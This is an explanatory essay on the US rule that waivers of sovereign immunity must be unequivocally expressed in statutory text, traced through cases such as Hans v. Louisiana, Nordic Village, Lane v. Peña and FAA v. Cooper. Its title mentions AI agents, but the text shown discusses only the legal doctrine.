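# The unequivocal-expression requirement for waivers of sovereign immunity, and what it suggests for AI agents

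## Sovereign immunity and how a statute can lift it

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In the United States it protects the federal government, the fifty states and Native American tribes, but generally not cities and counties. A government usually consents by statute, and federal courts treat a statute as consent only if its text is unmistakable. This rule, the unequivocal-expression requirement, can decide a case regardless of what the government has done.

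*Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Obama* (2012) shows that a court will not infer a waiver of immunity from a statute's purpose. In 2004 the Treasury Department was investigating the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity, for links to terrorism. Two of the charity's lawyers, Wendell Belew and Asim Ghafoor, came to believe that the government had monitored them without a warrant. They sued under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets victims of unlawful surveillance claim damages. The trial court held the government liable and awarded each lawyer $20,400, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees. A unanimous appeals panel, in an opinion by Judge M. Margaret McKeown, overturned the awards. The Act allows a suit against "any person" who committed the violation, and its definition of a person includes federal employees, corporations and foreign powers but does not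 mention the United States. The trial judge had found consent implicit in the remedy, because hardly anyone except federal officials would carry out this kind of surveillance and the Act would otherwise offer little relief. That is a sensible reading of Congress's purpose, but the appeals court rejected it because consent to suit cannot be implied. The court never decided whether the surveillance had been lawful.

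### Where the immunity comes from

Judges created the United States' immunity from suit, which no clause of the Constitution grants. Article III, which sets out the power of the federal courts, extends that power to "controversies to which the United States shall be a party". Justia's *Cases to Which the United States is a Party* traces the immunity to two remarks, neither of which was necessary to the decision it appeared in. In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), Chief Justice John Jay suggested that a suit against the United States would fail because the courts had no power they could call on to enforce a judgment. In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), Chief Justice John Marshall reported a "universally received opinion" that no such suit was possible. Both remarks were made against the background of English common law, under which subjects could not sue the Crown in its own courts without its consent.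 They led to the settled rule that only Congress, by statute, can consent to suit on behalf of the United States.

The states' immunity does have a basis in the Constitution's text, but a narrow one. In *Chisholm*, the Supreme Court let a citizen of South Carolina sue Georgia because Article III also covers controversies between a state and citizens of another state. The decision alarmed the states, and the Eleventh Amendment, ratified in 1795, reversed it. The amendment denies federal courts power over suits against a state by citizens of other states or of foreign countries, but does not mention a state's own citizens.

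Nearly a century later, a Louisiana citizen named Hans tried to use that gap. Louisiana had issued bonds in 1874 and promised in its constitution never to impair them. Its new constitution of 1879 cancelled the interest due on January 1, 1880 and redirected any taxes collected to pay it to general expenses. Hans held coupons for $87,500 of that interest. He sued the state in federal court, relying on the clause of the U.S. Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts, and argued that federal courts may hear any case arising under the Constitution, whoever the parties are.

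Hans lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890). Justice Joseph Bradley admitted that the words of the Eleventh Amendment did not cover Hans, and relied on history instead. Before the Constitution was ratified, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Marshall had all assured doubters that individuals could not sue a state. Bradley wrote that it was "almost an absurdity on its face" to suppose that the states would have adopted the Amendment if it had included a proviso letting citizens sue their own states in cases under federal law. He also noted that the statute on which Hans relied for jurisdiction gave federal courts power "concurrent" with that of the state courts, which could not hear such suits either.

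The argument had a weakness, which Bradley acknowledged. Marshall had observed in *Cohens* that a suit falling outside the Amendment's words would be governed by the general grant of power over federal questions, and this favored Hans. Bradley set the observation aside as unnecessary to the decision in *Cohens*, although the federal government's own immunity rests in part on another such remark in the same opinion. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Hans could not sue but thought that *Chisholm* had read the original Constitution correctly. The result has lasted, and state immunity today extends well beyond the text of the Eleventh Amendment, though lawyers still call it Eleventh Amendment immunity.

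### Consent, waiver and abrogation

A sovereign's consent is its agreement to be sued, and a waiver is the act of giving that consent. Congress waives the immunity of the United States, and a state can waive its own, most plainly through its legislature. The sovereign also sets the terms, such as which court may hear the claim, how soon the claimant must file and what the court may award. It can later change those terms or withdraw its consent, even while suits are pending. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Hans* relied on an earlier case, *Beers v. Arkansas*, in which Arkansas had allowed suits on its bonds and then, while some of those suits were pending, required the holders to file the bonds in court. Chief Justice Roger Taney upheld the requirement. He reasoned that the statute permitting the suits was ordinary legislation and not a contract with the bondholders, so the state could have repealed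 it outright and ended their cases.

In abrogation, unlike waiver, Congress removes the immunity of another sovereign, usually a state, without that sovereign's consent. A court must then decide whether Congress had the constitutional power to do so, as well as whether it made its purpose clear. The question of power does not arise when Congress waives the immunity of the United States. Judges do not always distinguish the two terms. In *Lane v. Peña* (1996), as FindLaw reproduces it, the Supreme Court described an act of Congress that exposed the states to suit as a "waiver" of their immunity.

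### A waiver and a cause of action

Lifting the immunity lets a plaintiff into court, but the plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring the particular claim. In Al-Haramain, the surveillance statute supplied a cause of action but did not waive immunity. John Meyer, a savings-bank executive in California, had a waiver but no cause of action.

State regulators seized Meyer's employer, Fidelity Savings and Loan, in 1982 and put a federal agency, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, in charge of it. The agency's representative, Robert Pattullo, fired Meyer under its policy of dismissing the senior managers of failed institutions. Meyer sued both Pattullo and the agency, claiming that California law gave him a right to his job and that the agency had taken it without the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. A jury found for Pattullo based on qualified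 immunity (a defense that shields individual officials from many damages claims), but awarded Meyer $130,000 against the agency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had by then replaced the agency, appealed.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Meyer* (1994), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for all nine justices that the courts below had run together two "analytically distinct" questions. He began with immunity because it is jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to decide the claim without a waiver. Congress had waived the agency's immunity by giving it power "to sue and be sued", and the Court reads such clauses broadly, although it usually reads waivers narrowly. The government argued that the clause should allow only claims that someone could bring against a private business, which ordinarily cannot violate the Fifth Amendment. Thomas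 answered that earlier cases had treated the liability of private businesses as a minimum for such agencies but had not made it a maximum.

That settled the question of immunity, but Meyer also needed a cause of action, and no statute gave him a claim for damages. He relied on *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), in which the Court had itself created a damages claim against individual federal officers who violate the Constitution. He asked the justices to extend it to agencies, and they refused. Thomas reasoned that *Bivens* exists to deter individual officers, and that nobody would bother to sue an officer protected by qualified immunity if they could sue the agency instead. An extension might also cost the government enormous sums, which was a matter for Congress to weigh. Congress had considered several bills to create such a remedy since 1979 and had passed none. Meyer therefore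 received nothing, despite the full waiver of immunity and a jury verdict in his favor.

### The general federal waivers

Congress has passed many waivers for particular subjects. One lets taxpayers seek damages when Internal Revenue Service employees disregard the tax code. Three statutes contain the main general waivers.

The Tucker Act of 1887 allows claims for money against the United States based on a contract, a statute, a regulation or the Constitution. Most of these claims go to a specialized court, now called the Court of Federal Claims. The Act does not create a right to be paid, so the claimant has to find that right in the contract or in some other law.

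The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 covers injuries that federal employees cause by negligent or wrongful acts in the course of their work. It makes the United States liable if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act took place, subject to exceptions that include claims arising in foreign countries. Because liability under the Act depends on state law, it does not cover claims like Meyer's that the government violated the federal Constitution.

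Section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets a person wronged by an agency ask a court for "relief other than money damages". In practice, that means an order cancelling the agency's decision or requiring it to act. The Supreme Court cited this section in *Lane* to show that Congress can allow suits against the government without waiving the government's immunity from damages.

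### Suing without a waiver

Without a waiver, a person can often still sue an official. The leading case is *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railroad rates and set heavy penalties for charging more, and railroad shareholders persuaded a federal court to order the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the new rates. Young disobeyed, and the court held him in contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law cannot have the state's authority to do so, and that an order against him is therefore not a suit against the state. This is something of a fiction, since the order stops the state's policy just as an order naming the state would. But it allows federal courts to halt continuing violations of federal law while leaving the state's immunity in place. The order can govern only future conduct and cannot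 make the state treasury pay for past harm.

Plaintiffs can use the same device against federal officials, within limits that Chief Justice Fred Vinson set in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corporation* (1949). A company said that the War Assets Administration had sold it surplus coal and then refused to deliver it, and sought an order against the agency's head. The Court dismissed the suit as one against the United States. The administrator had legal power to decide whether to deliver the coal, so even a decision that broke the contract was the government's act. A plaintiff has to show that the official went beyond the powers Congress gave him or violated the Constitution. Plaintiffs have needed this route much less against federal agencies since 1976, when Congress added the waiver in section 702, but it remains essential against the states.

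Someone who wants money can sue the official personally, as Meyer sued Pattullo, but risks losing to qualified immunity, as Meyer did. People also have some protection when a state acts against them. The Court rejected Hans's suit but said that if a state tries to seize property or rights already acquired under its contracts, the owner can resist in court.

### "Unequivocally expressed"

The wording that courts now repeat comes from *United States v. King* (1969). The Army had retired Colonel John King for length of service. King argued that it should have retired him for disability, which would have given him a tax exemption, and he sued in the Court of Claims for the extra tax he had paid. The court agreed with the government that this was really a claim for a tax refund and that King had not shown he had filed for one in time. But it suggested that he might proceed under the Declaratory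 Judgment Act of 1934, which allows "any court of the United States" to declare the rights of the parties in a case within its jurisdiction. The court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to exclude the Court of Claims.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, held that this got the presumption backwards. The Court of Claims had power only so far as the United States had waived its immunity, and a waiver "cannot be implied but must be unequivocally expressed", so King lost if the statute was silent. Black presented this as settled law and cited the Court's decision in *United States v. Sherwood* (1941). In that case, a New York court had given a creditor permission to sue the United States on his debtor's contract with the government. The justices held that the trial court had no jurisdiction because courts must strictly interpret a waiver of sovereign immunity. In *McMahon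 v. United States* (1951), which OpenJurist reproduces, the Court interpreted a time limit against an injured seaman for much the same reason, saying that waivers should be construed "strictly in favor of the sovereign".

The precedents do not quite match the sentence that Black drew from them. In both *Sherwood* and *McMahon*, Congress had plainly waived some immunity, and the dispute was over how much. Those cases concern the strict construction of a waiver's scope, which *Federal Sovereign Immunity Jurisprudence* (Sisk, 2008), citing the legal scholar Richard Fallon, counts as part of the traditional account of sovereign immunity. A closer precedent is *Twin Cities Properties v. United States*, a 1935 Court of Claims decision that Black endorsed. The court had refused to apply the Declaratory Judgment Act to the government, reasoning that Congress would have used express language if it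 had wanted that result.

The Supreme Court repeated Black's formula in *United States v. Mitchell* (1980), and McKeown quoted it from there when she rejected the wiretapping award. Hundreds of other decisions cite it. The formula does not specify where the unequivocal expression has to appear. Black looked for a sign of consent in both the text and the history of the Declaratory Judgment Act and found none in either.

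## When Congress has waived federal immunity: Lane v. Peña

In 1992 the Supreme Court settled where the unequivocal expression has to appear: in the text of a statute. Speeches and committee reports from the time when Congress passed the statute cannot make up for missing words. The Court also spelled out how clear the text must be. If it has even one plausible reading under which the government keeps its immunity, the government wins. A court that follows these rulings proceeds roughly like this:

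1. It finds the words that the plaintiff says waive the immunity. The statute's general purpose will not do, and neither will a broad grant of jurisdiction to the courts.
2. It asks whether those words cover the kind of relief the plaintiff wants, because consent to a court order is not consent to pay damages.
3. It looks for a plausible reading of the words, in the setting of the whole statute, that leaves the immunity intact. Legislative history, meaning the record of what members of Congress and their committees said about the bill, cannot eliminate such a reading.
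4. If a reading of that kind survives, it rules for the government, even if the plaintiff's reading is also plausible.

The Court developed this rule in a dispute over $20,000. Four years later, it applied the rule in Lane v. Peña, the case of a student whom a federal academy had dismissed for having diabetes.

### Nordic Village and the Bankruptcy Code

Nordic Village, Inc. filed for bankruptcy in March 1984. About four months later, Josef Lah, an officer and shareholder, drew a $26,000 check on the company's account and used $20,000 of it to pay his own taxes. The Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee, who gathers a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors, undo such an unauthorized payment and recover the money from whoever received it. Nordic Village's trustee sued the Internal Revenue Service and won in the bankruptcy court, the district court and the court of appeals. The government first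 raised sovereign immunity on appeal.

The trustee relied on section 106(c) of the Code as it then stood. Under that subsection, "notwithstanding any assertion of sovereign immunity", any provision of the Code containing the word "creditor", "entity" or "governmental unit" applied to governmental units, and a court's determination of an issue arising under such a provision bound them. Read literally, the subsection seemed to authorize the suit, because the Code counted the United States as a governmental unit and its provision on recovering payments contains the word "entity".

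In *United States v. Nordic Village, Inc.* (1992), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for seven justices that section 106(c) did not waive immunity from claims for money. He accepted that the section waived some immunity, but he found two ways to read it that excluded such claims.

One possible reading took the two clauses of subsection (c) together. The clause with the trigger words identified the disputes a court could hear, and the clause about determinations identified what the court could do about them. The court could declare the government's rights and duties or issue an order, but it could not award a payment. The neighboring subsections supported this reading. Subsections (a) and (b) let a bankrupt estate bring certain claims against a government that had its own claim in the bankruptcy, and they used the word "claim", which the Code defines as a right to payment. Subsection (c) referred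 only to determining issues. If its trigger words had exposed the government to every kind of suit, the limits in (a) and (b) would hardly have mattered, and the clause about determinations would have had no effect. Subsection (c) still had a use on Scalia's reading, because it let a bankruptcy court determine how much tax a bankrupt owed, which the government had repeatedly resisted on grounds of immunity before 1978.

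The alternative was to read the two clauses separately but give weight to the subsection's opening words, "Except as provided in subsections (a) and (b)". Those words could mean that a claim belonging to the estate, like the trustee's, could proceed only under (a) or (b). Both readings were plausible, "which is enough" to show that the trustee's reading was not unambiguous, so Scalia did not have to decide which reading was best.

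*Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the official text of the Code on govinfo, prints the sponsors' explanation of section 106(c) of the 1978 Code. They said they included the subsection to satisfy the courts' requirement of an express waiver, and that it extended beyond tax determinations and allowed a trustee to use "avoiding powers" against a governmental unit. These are powers to undo transfers, and Nordic Village's trustee was using one. Undoing a payment does little for creditors unless the money comes back, so the sponsors came close to describing this suit.

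Scalia gave the statement no weight. Where the text is unclear, he wrote, clarity "cannot be supplied by a committee report". Four justices had taken the same position in *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance* (1989), which concerned a state's immunity under the same subsection, and Scalia's opinion made it a holding. The position has some merit, because a judge who consulted the legislative history would have found Congress's documents in conflict. But the sponsors had addressed that conflict by declaring that their statement overruled "contrary language" in an earlier House report.

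Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, dissented from Scalia's opinion. He thought the text and the history both favored the trustee, and the Court had left creditors and shareholders to bear the loss of money an officer had taken from them. The Court might want Congress to draft more precisely in future, but he thought this did not excuse its refusal to work out what an existing statute meant.

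Congress rewrote section 106 in October 1994 and applied the new version to pending bankruptcies. The section now provides that sovereign immunity "is abrogated as to a governmental unit", which covers both federal and state governments. It lists about sixty sections of the Code by number, including the two that Nordic Village's trustee had used, and allows a judgment "awarding a money recovery" but no punitive damages. The Department of Justice's *Sovereign Immunity*, a chapter of its manual for government lawyers, quotes a statement in the Congressional Record that the new text "effectively overrule[s]" both *Hoffman* and *Nordic Village*. The manual adds that the rewrite creates no new causes of action, so a trustee must still find the right to recover elsewhere. Congress had shown that it could satisfy the Court's test, but only after sixteen years and two defeats in the Supreme Court.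 The sponsors of the original subsection had believed in 1978 that it was already an express waiver.

### A cadet with diabetes

In July 1991, James Griffin Lane entered the United States Merchant Marine Academy, a federal college that trains officers for merchant ships and the armed forces, after passing a Department of Defense physical examination. During his first year, a private doctor found that he had diabetes, and Lane reported it. The Academy held a hearing and dismissed him in December 1992 because the Navy did not commission people with insulin-dependent diabetes as reserve officers. Lane appealed to the Maritime Administration, the part of the Department of Transportation that runs the Academy, and lost. He then sued the Secretary of Transportation for reinstatement and damages under section 504(a) of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination in federal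 programs.

Lane won at first. In October 1994, according to *Brief for the Respondents* by the government's lawyers Days, Hunger and colleagues, the trial judge found that no statute clearly required every cadet to qualify for a reserve commission. The Academy had removed Lane solely because of his diabetes, without trying to accommodate him or assessing his individual case. The judge ordered his reinstatement and held that he had a right to damages. Seven weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in another case, *Dorsey v. Department of Labor*, that the Act did not waive the government's immunity from damages, and the judge withdrew the damages ruling. A federal appeals court in California had reached the opposite conclusion in 1991, and the Supreme Court resolved the conflict in *Lane v. Peña* (1996).

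By then the government had dropped its appeal against Lane's reinstatement and no longer disputed that it had broken the law. Lane had gone back to his studies. The parties had agreed that his expenses and two years of lost earnings came to about $75,000. They still disagreed about whether Congress had consented to pay for those losses.

Sovereign immunity did not bar Lane's reinstatement, because section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act already allowed suits for relief other than money damages. Days and colleagues argued that this limit applied whether Lane's cause of action came from that Act or from section 504 itself. Lane therefore had to find a waiver for his $75,000 in damages in the Rehabilitation Act or its amendments.

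### The "Federal provider"

In 1973, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act applied only to programs receiving federal money, such as a school or hospital with a federal grant. In 1978 Congress extended it to "any program or activity conducted by any Executive agency". That plainly covered the Academy, but the section does not mention remedies.

Congress added section 505, which covers remedies, in the same year. Section 505(a)(2) provides the remedies of Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds. Those remedies include damages for intentional violations. But section 505(a)(2) gives them to people wronged by a "recipient of Federal assistance or Federal provider of such assistance", and omits the phrase about programs that an agency conducts itself.

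Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1996), writing for seven justices, treated that omission as close to decisive. She reasoned that a waiver had to extend "unambiguously" to claims for money, and that the words "Federal provider" covered, at most, agencies acting as funders. Lane argued that the Department of Transportation was a provider because it pays for highways, railroads and airports, and that section 505(a)(2) applies to "any act" of a provider, even one unrelated to funding. O'Connor rejected this because courts construe a waiver's scope strictly. Lane's lawyer, Walter Smith, had also conceded at oral argument that the Department was not a provider with respect to the Academy, which it manages itself.

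A justice raised a further difficulty with the argument in the hearing transcribed in the Supreme Court's *James Griffin Lane v. Federico Pena* (1996). On Lane's reading, an agency would owe damages for discrimination in its own operations only if it also ran a grant program. Smith agreed that this made little sense and said it supported his main argument, that Congress had meant every federal agency that discriminates to pay damages.

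Smith argued that the two sections did not match because the House had written the extension of the ban, the Senate had written the remedies, and the committee that combined the bills never reconciled the wording. That may well be true, but it does not help a plaintiff under the Court's test, because a careless omission leaves the text as unclear as a deliberate one.

O'Connor gave the omission more weight because Congress had been precise elsewhere in the same Act. Section 501 covers disability discrimination by the federal government as an employer, and section 505(a)(1) provides remedies for "any complaint" under it. Congress could have written "any complaint under section 504" in section 505(a)(2) but did not. In 1991 Congress also expressly allowed capped compensatory damages for certain violations of section 501. Section 505(b) allows attorney's fees to a winning party "other than the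 United States", which makes sense only if the United States can be the one that pays.

### Equal treatment

Lane argued more broadly that the government's position made the statute absurd. Under that position, federal agencies could face court orders and attorney's fees for discriminating in their own programs, and damages for discriminating as employers and perhaps as funders. Private recipients of federal money had to pay damages in full. Lane saw no reason for Congress to have withheld only damages, and only for discrimination in agencies' own programs.

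Lane relied on *Franklin v. Gwinnett County Public Schools* (1992), decided one day after *Nordic Village*, which held that federal judges may award any appropriate remedy for the violation of a federal right unless Congress clearly directs otherwise. O'Connor replied that *Franklin* concerned a school district and that immunity reverses the presumption when the defendant is the United States. If a statute is silent about remedies, damages are available against a school district but not against the federal government. She added that Congress had not been silent here, since section 505(a)(2) deals with remedies for violations of section 504 and leaves these agencies out. She admitted that the scheme was "somewhat bewildering" but said it was not wholly irrational, since the Administrative Procedure Act makes the same distinction.

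The government's lawyer, Beth Brinkmann, told the justices that Congress might have drawn the distinction because it knew what damages in employment cases looked like, whereas discrimination claims could arise in any program that any agency runs, at a cost nobody could estimate. When a justice asked whether anyone in Congress had thought about the matter for more than a second or two, she answered that they had not necessarily thought about it at all. Another justice suggested that the government's ultimate position must be that the result could be as illogical as the devil and "illogicality is not enough" to establish a waiver. Brinkmann did not think she needed to go that far, but accepted that this would be the government's position if she did. Her answers fit the test better than any account of what Congress intended, because a court following the test need not find that Congress chose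 to keep the immunity, only that it did not clearly choose to give it up.

### The equalization clause

Lane's last argument relied on section 1003 of the 1986 amendments to the Act, which Congress passed to undo *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985), a decision protecting the states from damages under section 504. The section first removes the states' immunity in plain terms. It then provides that remedies against a state are available to the same extent as in a suit against "any public or private entity other than a State". Lane argued that a federal agency is a public entity, so Congress must have assumed that federal agencies were already liable for damages.

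O'Connor said the argument had some force but rejected it because the clause had two other possible meanings. "Public entity" might refer only to bodies such as municipal hospitals and local school districts. The clause applies to several statutes, and section 504 is the only one named that also covers programs run by federal agencies. The clause might instead tie a state's liability to that of either public or private defendants, whichever owed less, or perhaps whichever owed more. That reading assumes the two groups may face different remedies. If they all faced the same remedies, as Lane claimed, Congress could have written "every other entity" instead of naming public and private entities separately.

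She found neither reading "entirely satisfactory", but said their existence was "fatal" to Lane's case. She also thought it would be ironic to find an unequivocal federal waiver in an ambiguous phrase of a provision that so clearly removed the states' immunity.

O'Connor described the two readings as "conceivable", while Scalia in *Nordic Village* had asked for plausible ones. The difference could matter, because a resourceful lawyer can conceive of a second meaning for almost any sentence, and if that were enough, hardly any statute would qualify as a waiver. But O'Connor also called the reading about hospitals and school districts "plausible", so her decision meets the *Nordic Village* standard too, and *Lane* need not be read as lowering it.

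The oral argument showed how uncertain the standard was in borderline cases. A justice asked Brinkmann whether a statute making "all public entities" liable for damages would reach the United States. She thought it probably would. When a justice objected that the Court's cases seemed to require something more specific, she agreed and said there would have to be some sign that Congress had the federal government in mind. A justice then asked about "all entities", and she said that would not be enough.

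### The dissent and the majority's answer

Stevens dissented again, this time joined by Justice Stephen Breyer. He noted that in 1973 Congress had copied section 504 almost word for word from Title VI, and that courts had unanimously held that people could sue to enforce Title VI, although the statute does not say so. *Franklin* had since confirmed that such a right to sue normally includes damages. In Stevens's view, section 504 had therefore allowed damages from the start. In 1978 Congress added federal agencies to the same sentence that already bound everyone else, and gave no hint that it wanted different remedies for them.

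He then explained the "Federal provider" clause that the majority had relied on. In 1978, before Congress passed section 505(a)(2), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had told agencies to use Title VI procedures to enforce section 504 against their grant recipients. A Senate report described section 505(a)(2) as writing that practice into law. On his account, the clause mentions providers because those procedures involve the agencies that provide the funds. It leaves out programs that agencies run themselves because Title VI has never covered them, and its main sanction, cutting off a recipient's funds, is meaningless when the agency is the offender. Stevens quoted the government's own brief for the point that it would have been "odd" for Congress to apply Title VI remedies there. If he was right, the omission is no evidence that Congress meant to spare agencies from damages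 under section 504 itself.

Stevens also found the consequences of the majority's reading impossible to believe. An agency would owe damages for discriminating when it funded others, but not for discriminating in its own programs. The states, whose dignity the Court had carefully protected in *Atascadero*, would face harsher remedies than federal agencies for the same conduct. Stevens found "not a scintilla of evidence" in the Act's purpose or history that Congress wanted an agency's liability to depend on whether it was funding others.

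These points reflected a disagreement about what the rule is for. Stevens accepted a presumption against waiver as a tie breaker for a judge who has studied all the evidence and remains in doubt. He argued that using it to exclude evidence obstructs the court's job of carrying out the will of Congress. In his view, Congress should not have to reenact provisions whose meaning was already clear to all but the most hostile reader, as it had done after *Atascadero*. He also thought it unfair to hold the Congress of 1978 to the standard of *Nordic Village*, because legislators then had "no reason to suspect" that the Supreme Court would, fourteen years later, adopt "a radically new and unforgiving approach" and apply it to existing statutes.

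O'Connor's direct reply to the dissent was brief. Congress had written a provision specifically about remedies for violations of section 504, and she wrote that it would be "a curious application" of sovereign immunity to treat the provision's omission of executive agencies as a sign that Congress meant to make them pay. She answered the complaint about fair warning only with her general statement that the requirement was "firmly grounded in our precedents".

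That statement is partly right. The Court had held in *King* in 1969 that a waiver cannot be implied, and the sponsors of the Bankruptcy Code showed in 1978, the year Congress amended section 504, that at least some legislators knew they had to waive immunity expressly. Lane asked for something close to an implied waiver, since on Stevens's own account courts had inferred both the right to sue under section 504 and the damages that came with it. But Congress could not have known in 1978 that judges would later disregard its explanations of an unclear text and let any plausible alternative reading defeat a waiver. Those parts of the rule were new, and they did the most harm in *Nordic Village*, where the sponsors had addressed the point.

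Legislative history probably would not have saved Lane's claim. Days and colleagues quoted the finding in *Dorsey* that the legislators who spoke about extending section 504 to federal agencies had "uttered not a word" about giving up immunity from damages. The best statement Lane could find was from Senator James Jeffords, who said in 1992, fourteen years after the amendment, that Congress had meant to let people sue federal agencies under section 504.

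## How far a waiver reaches: FAA v. Cooper

Lane lost because no statute clearly committed the government to paying damages for discrimination in an agency's own programs. In other cases, Congress has plainly agreed to pay something, but the parties dispute which claims or losses are covered. Courts then construe the waiver's scope strictly, reading ambiguous text as lifting no more immunity than it clearly lifts. The leading modern example is FAA v. Cooper, a pilot's suit under the Privacy Act of 1974, which controls how federal agencies handle records about individuals.

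### A pilot's medical records

Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot since 1964, learned in 1985 that he had HIV. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not then give medical certificates to people with the virus, and for some years he did not apply for one. In 1994 he obtained a certificate by concealing his diagnosis and medication, and he later renewed it four times. When his health got worse in 1995, he told the Social Security Administration about his condition and received disability benefits for a year.

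In 2002 the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, began a joint investigation with Social Security to find medically unfit pilots. The Department sent Social Security the names of 45,000 licensed pilots in northern California, and Social Security returned a spreadsheet of those who had received disability benefits, including Cooper. He admitted what he had done, pleaded guilty to making a false official writing, and received two years of probation and a $1,000 fine. The FAA revoked his pilot's certificate but later gave him a new one.

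The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to give a person's record to another agency without that person's written consent. It makes an exception for law enforcement if the head of the agency that wants the record asks for it in writing. The agencies could easily have followed that procedure, but the trial court found that they had not. Cooper sued them for humiliation, mental anguish and fear of social ostracism, but did not claim to have lost any money.

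When an agency's violation is intentional or willful, the Act makes the United States liable for "actual damages" and guarantees at least $1,000 to "a person entitled to recovery". The trial judge found the phrase "actual damages" ambiguous, applied strict construction and ruled for the government. A federal appeals court reversed, holding that the phrase could not plausibly be limited to financial loss. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court that this limited reading was plausible, and Cooper recovered nothing. Three justices dissented, and Justice Elena Kagan took no part.

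### The case for financial loss only

Alito accepted that Congress had consented to suits for damages under the Act. But he treated doubt about how far a waiver goes the same way as doubt about whether one exists. Congress does not have to use any particular phrase, he wrote, but the scope of the waiver must be clear from the text once a court applies the ordinary tools of interpretation. If it is not, the court adopts the reading most favorable to the government.

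Alito started with the 1968 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, the latest available to Congress in 1974. It defined actual damages as compensation for "actual and real loss or injury", in contrast to nominal or punitive damages. Alito found this circular, because the dispute was over which losses counted as actual. Several courts had read "actual damages" in the Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act to include humiliation and distress, while other courts had limited the same phrase in copyright and securities statutes to economic loss. Alito concluded that the phrase has no fixed meaning and that a court has to look at the statute around it.

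The Privacy Act protects much the same interests as defamation law, so Justice Alito looked there for the background Congress had in mind. Under the traditional rules for some kinds of slander and libel, a plaintiff had to prove "special damages", meaning a financial loss, before recovering "general damages" for injured reputation and feelings, which required no specific proof.

The Court had already compared the two bodies of law in *Doe v. Chao* (2004). The Department of Labor had disclosed the Social Security number of a man claiming benefits for black lung disease. He sought the guaranteed $1,000, saying the disclosure had worried him badly, though he could show little other harm. The Court held that the guarantee protects only people who prove some actual damages. Doe had argued that it would be peculiar to guarantee money only to those who could prove a loss, and the Court replied that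 defamation law had long done something similar. The Court did not decide what "actual damages" meant.

Alito also reasoned that if the $1,000 corresponds to general damages, the actual damages that a plaintiff must prove first correspond to special damages. Some courts had used "actual" to mean "special" in defamation cases, one of them as early as 1891.

Alito's best evidence was a change Congress made while drafting the Act. The Senate's bill allowed "actual and general damages", and the House's bill allowed only "actual damages". The final Act used the House's wording and set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether the government should be liable for general damages. The commission recommended this in 1977, but Congress never amended the Act. Alito reasoned that defamation law has only two kinds of compensatory damages, general and special, so a statute that leaves out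 general damages must mean special damages. The commission had read the Act the same way.

He thought Congress probably meant this, and did not claim that Cooper's reading was inconceivable. But he needed only to show that the government's reading was plausible. Since it was, Congress had not spoken unequivocally, and the waiver did not cover emotional distress.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation clearly favored Cooper. The dictionary entry that Alito called circular also gave "compensatory damages" as a synonym for "actual damages", and the Court itself had said in 1876 that the two phrases meant the same thing. She noted that Alito's examples of the narrow meaning came from statutes that either expressly measured damages in money or protected interests, such as copyright,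 whose violation normally costs the owner money, whereas an invasion of privacy normally causes distress.

Her dissent also points out that the Act requires agencies to protect their records against breaches that could cause "embarrassment". On the majority's reading, an agency could deliberately ignore that duty and owe nothing to the people it embarrassed.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from Congress's decision to drop general damages. Sotomayor pointed out that the Court in *Doe* had described general damages as presumed damages, which a plaintiff receives without proving any harm. If Congress removed only those, plaintiffs could still be compensated for every kind of harm they can prove. Alito answered that general damages could also compensate for proven distress, so the type of harm set them apart. Sotomayor replied that general damages had also covered financial losses the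 plaintiff could not prove, so the type of harm did not set them apart either.

Sotomayor added that a Congress familiar with defamation law would have written "special damages" if it had meant them. The majority also followed defamation law only in part. At common law, a plaintiff who proved special damages could also recover for distress, but under the majority's reading a plaintiff cannot recover for distress even after proving a financial loss. Someone who spends $5 because of a violation can therefore collect $1,000, while someone with severe mental anguish and no expenses collects nothing. Alito did not think it absurd to limit the government's liability to financial losses a plaintiff can prove.

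Sotomayor's strongest textual evidence was the Act's statement of purpose, which Congress enacted along with the rest. It lists, among the Act's safeguards, making agencies subject to suit for "any damages which occur as a result of willful or intentional action". Alito quoted the beginning of the same sentence, about protecting people from invasions of privacy, but did not discuss the words about damages. Those words do not settle the matter, because a general statement of purpose can be broader than the detailed provisions, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that Congress meant to leave out the most common harm.

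### How much strict construction contributed

In *Richlin Security Service Co. v. Chertoff* (2008), Alito wrote that strict construction is one tool of interpretation and does not displace the others. He and Sotomayor both quoted that passage in *Cooper*, but they disagreed about whether the other tools left anything unresolved.

Alito's argument from defamation law could have supported the result without strict construction, since he thought his reading was the more likely one. But he seems to have used the rule for more than confirmation. When Cooper relied on the decisions under the housing and credit statutes, Alito answered that "most importantly" none of them had involved sovereign immunity. One of Sotomayor's main inferences was that because the Act seeks to prevent emotional as well as financial harm, Congress must have meant the government to pay for both. Alito conceded that this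 was plausible but objected that it "surely is not unavoidable".

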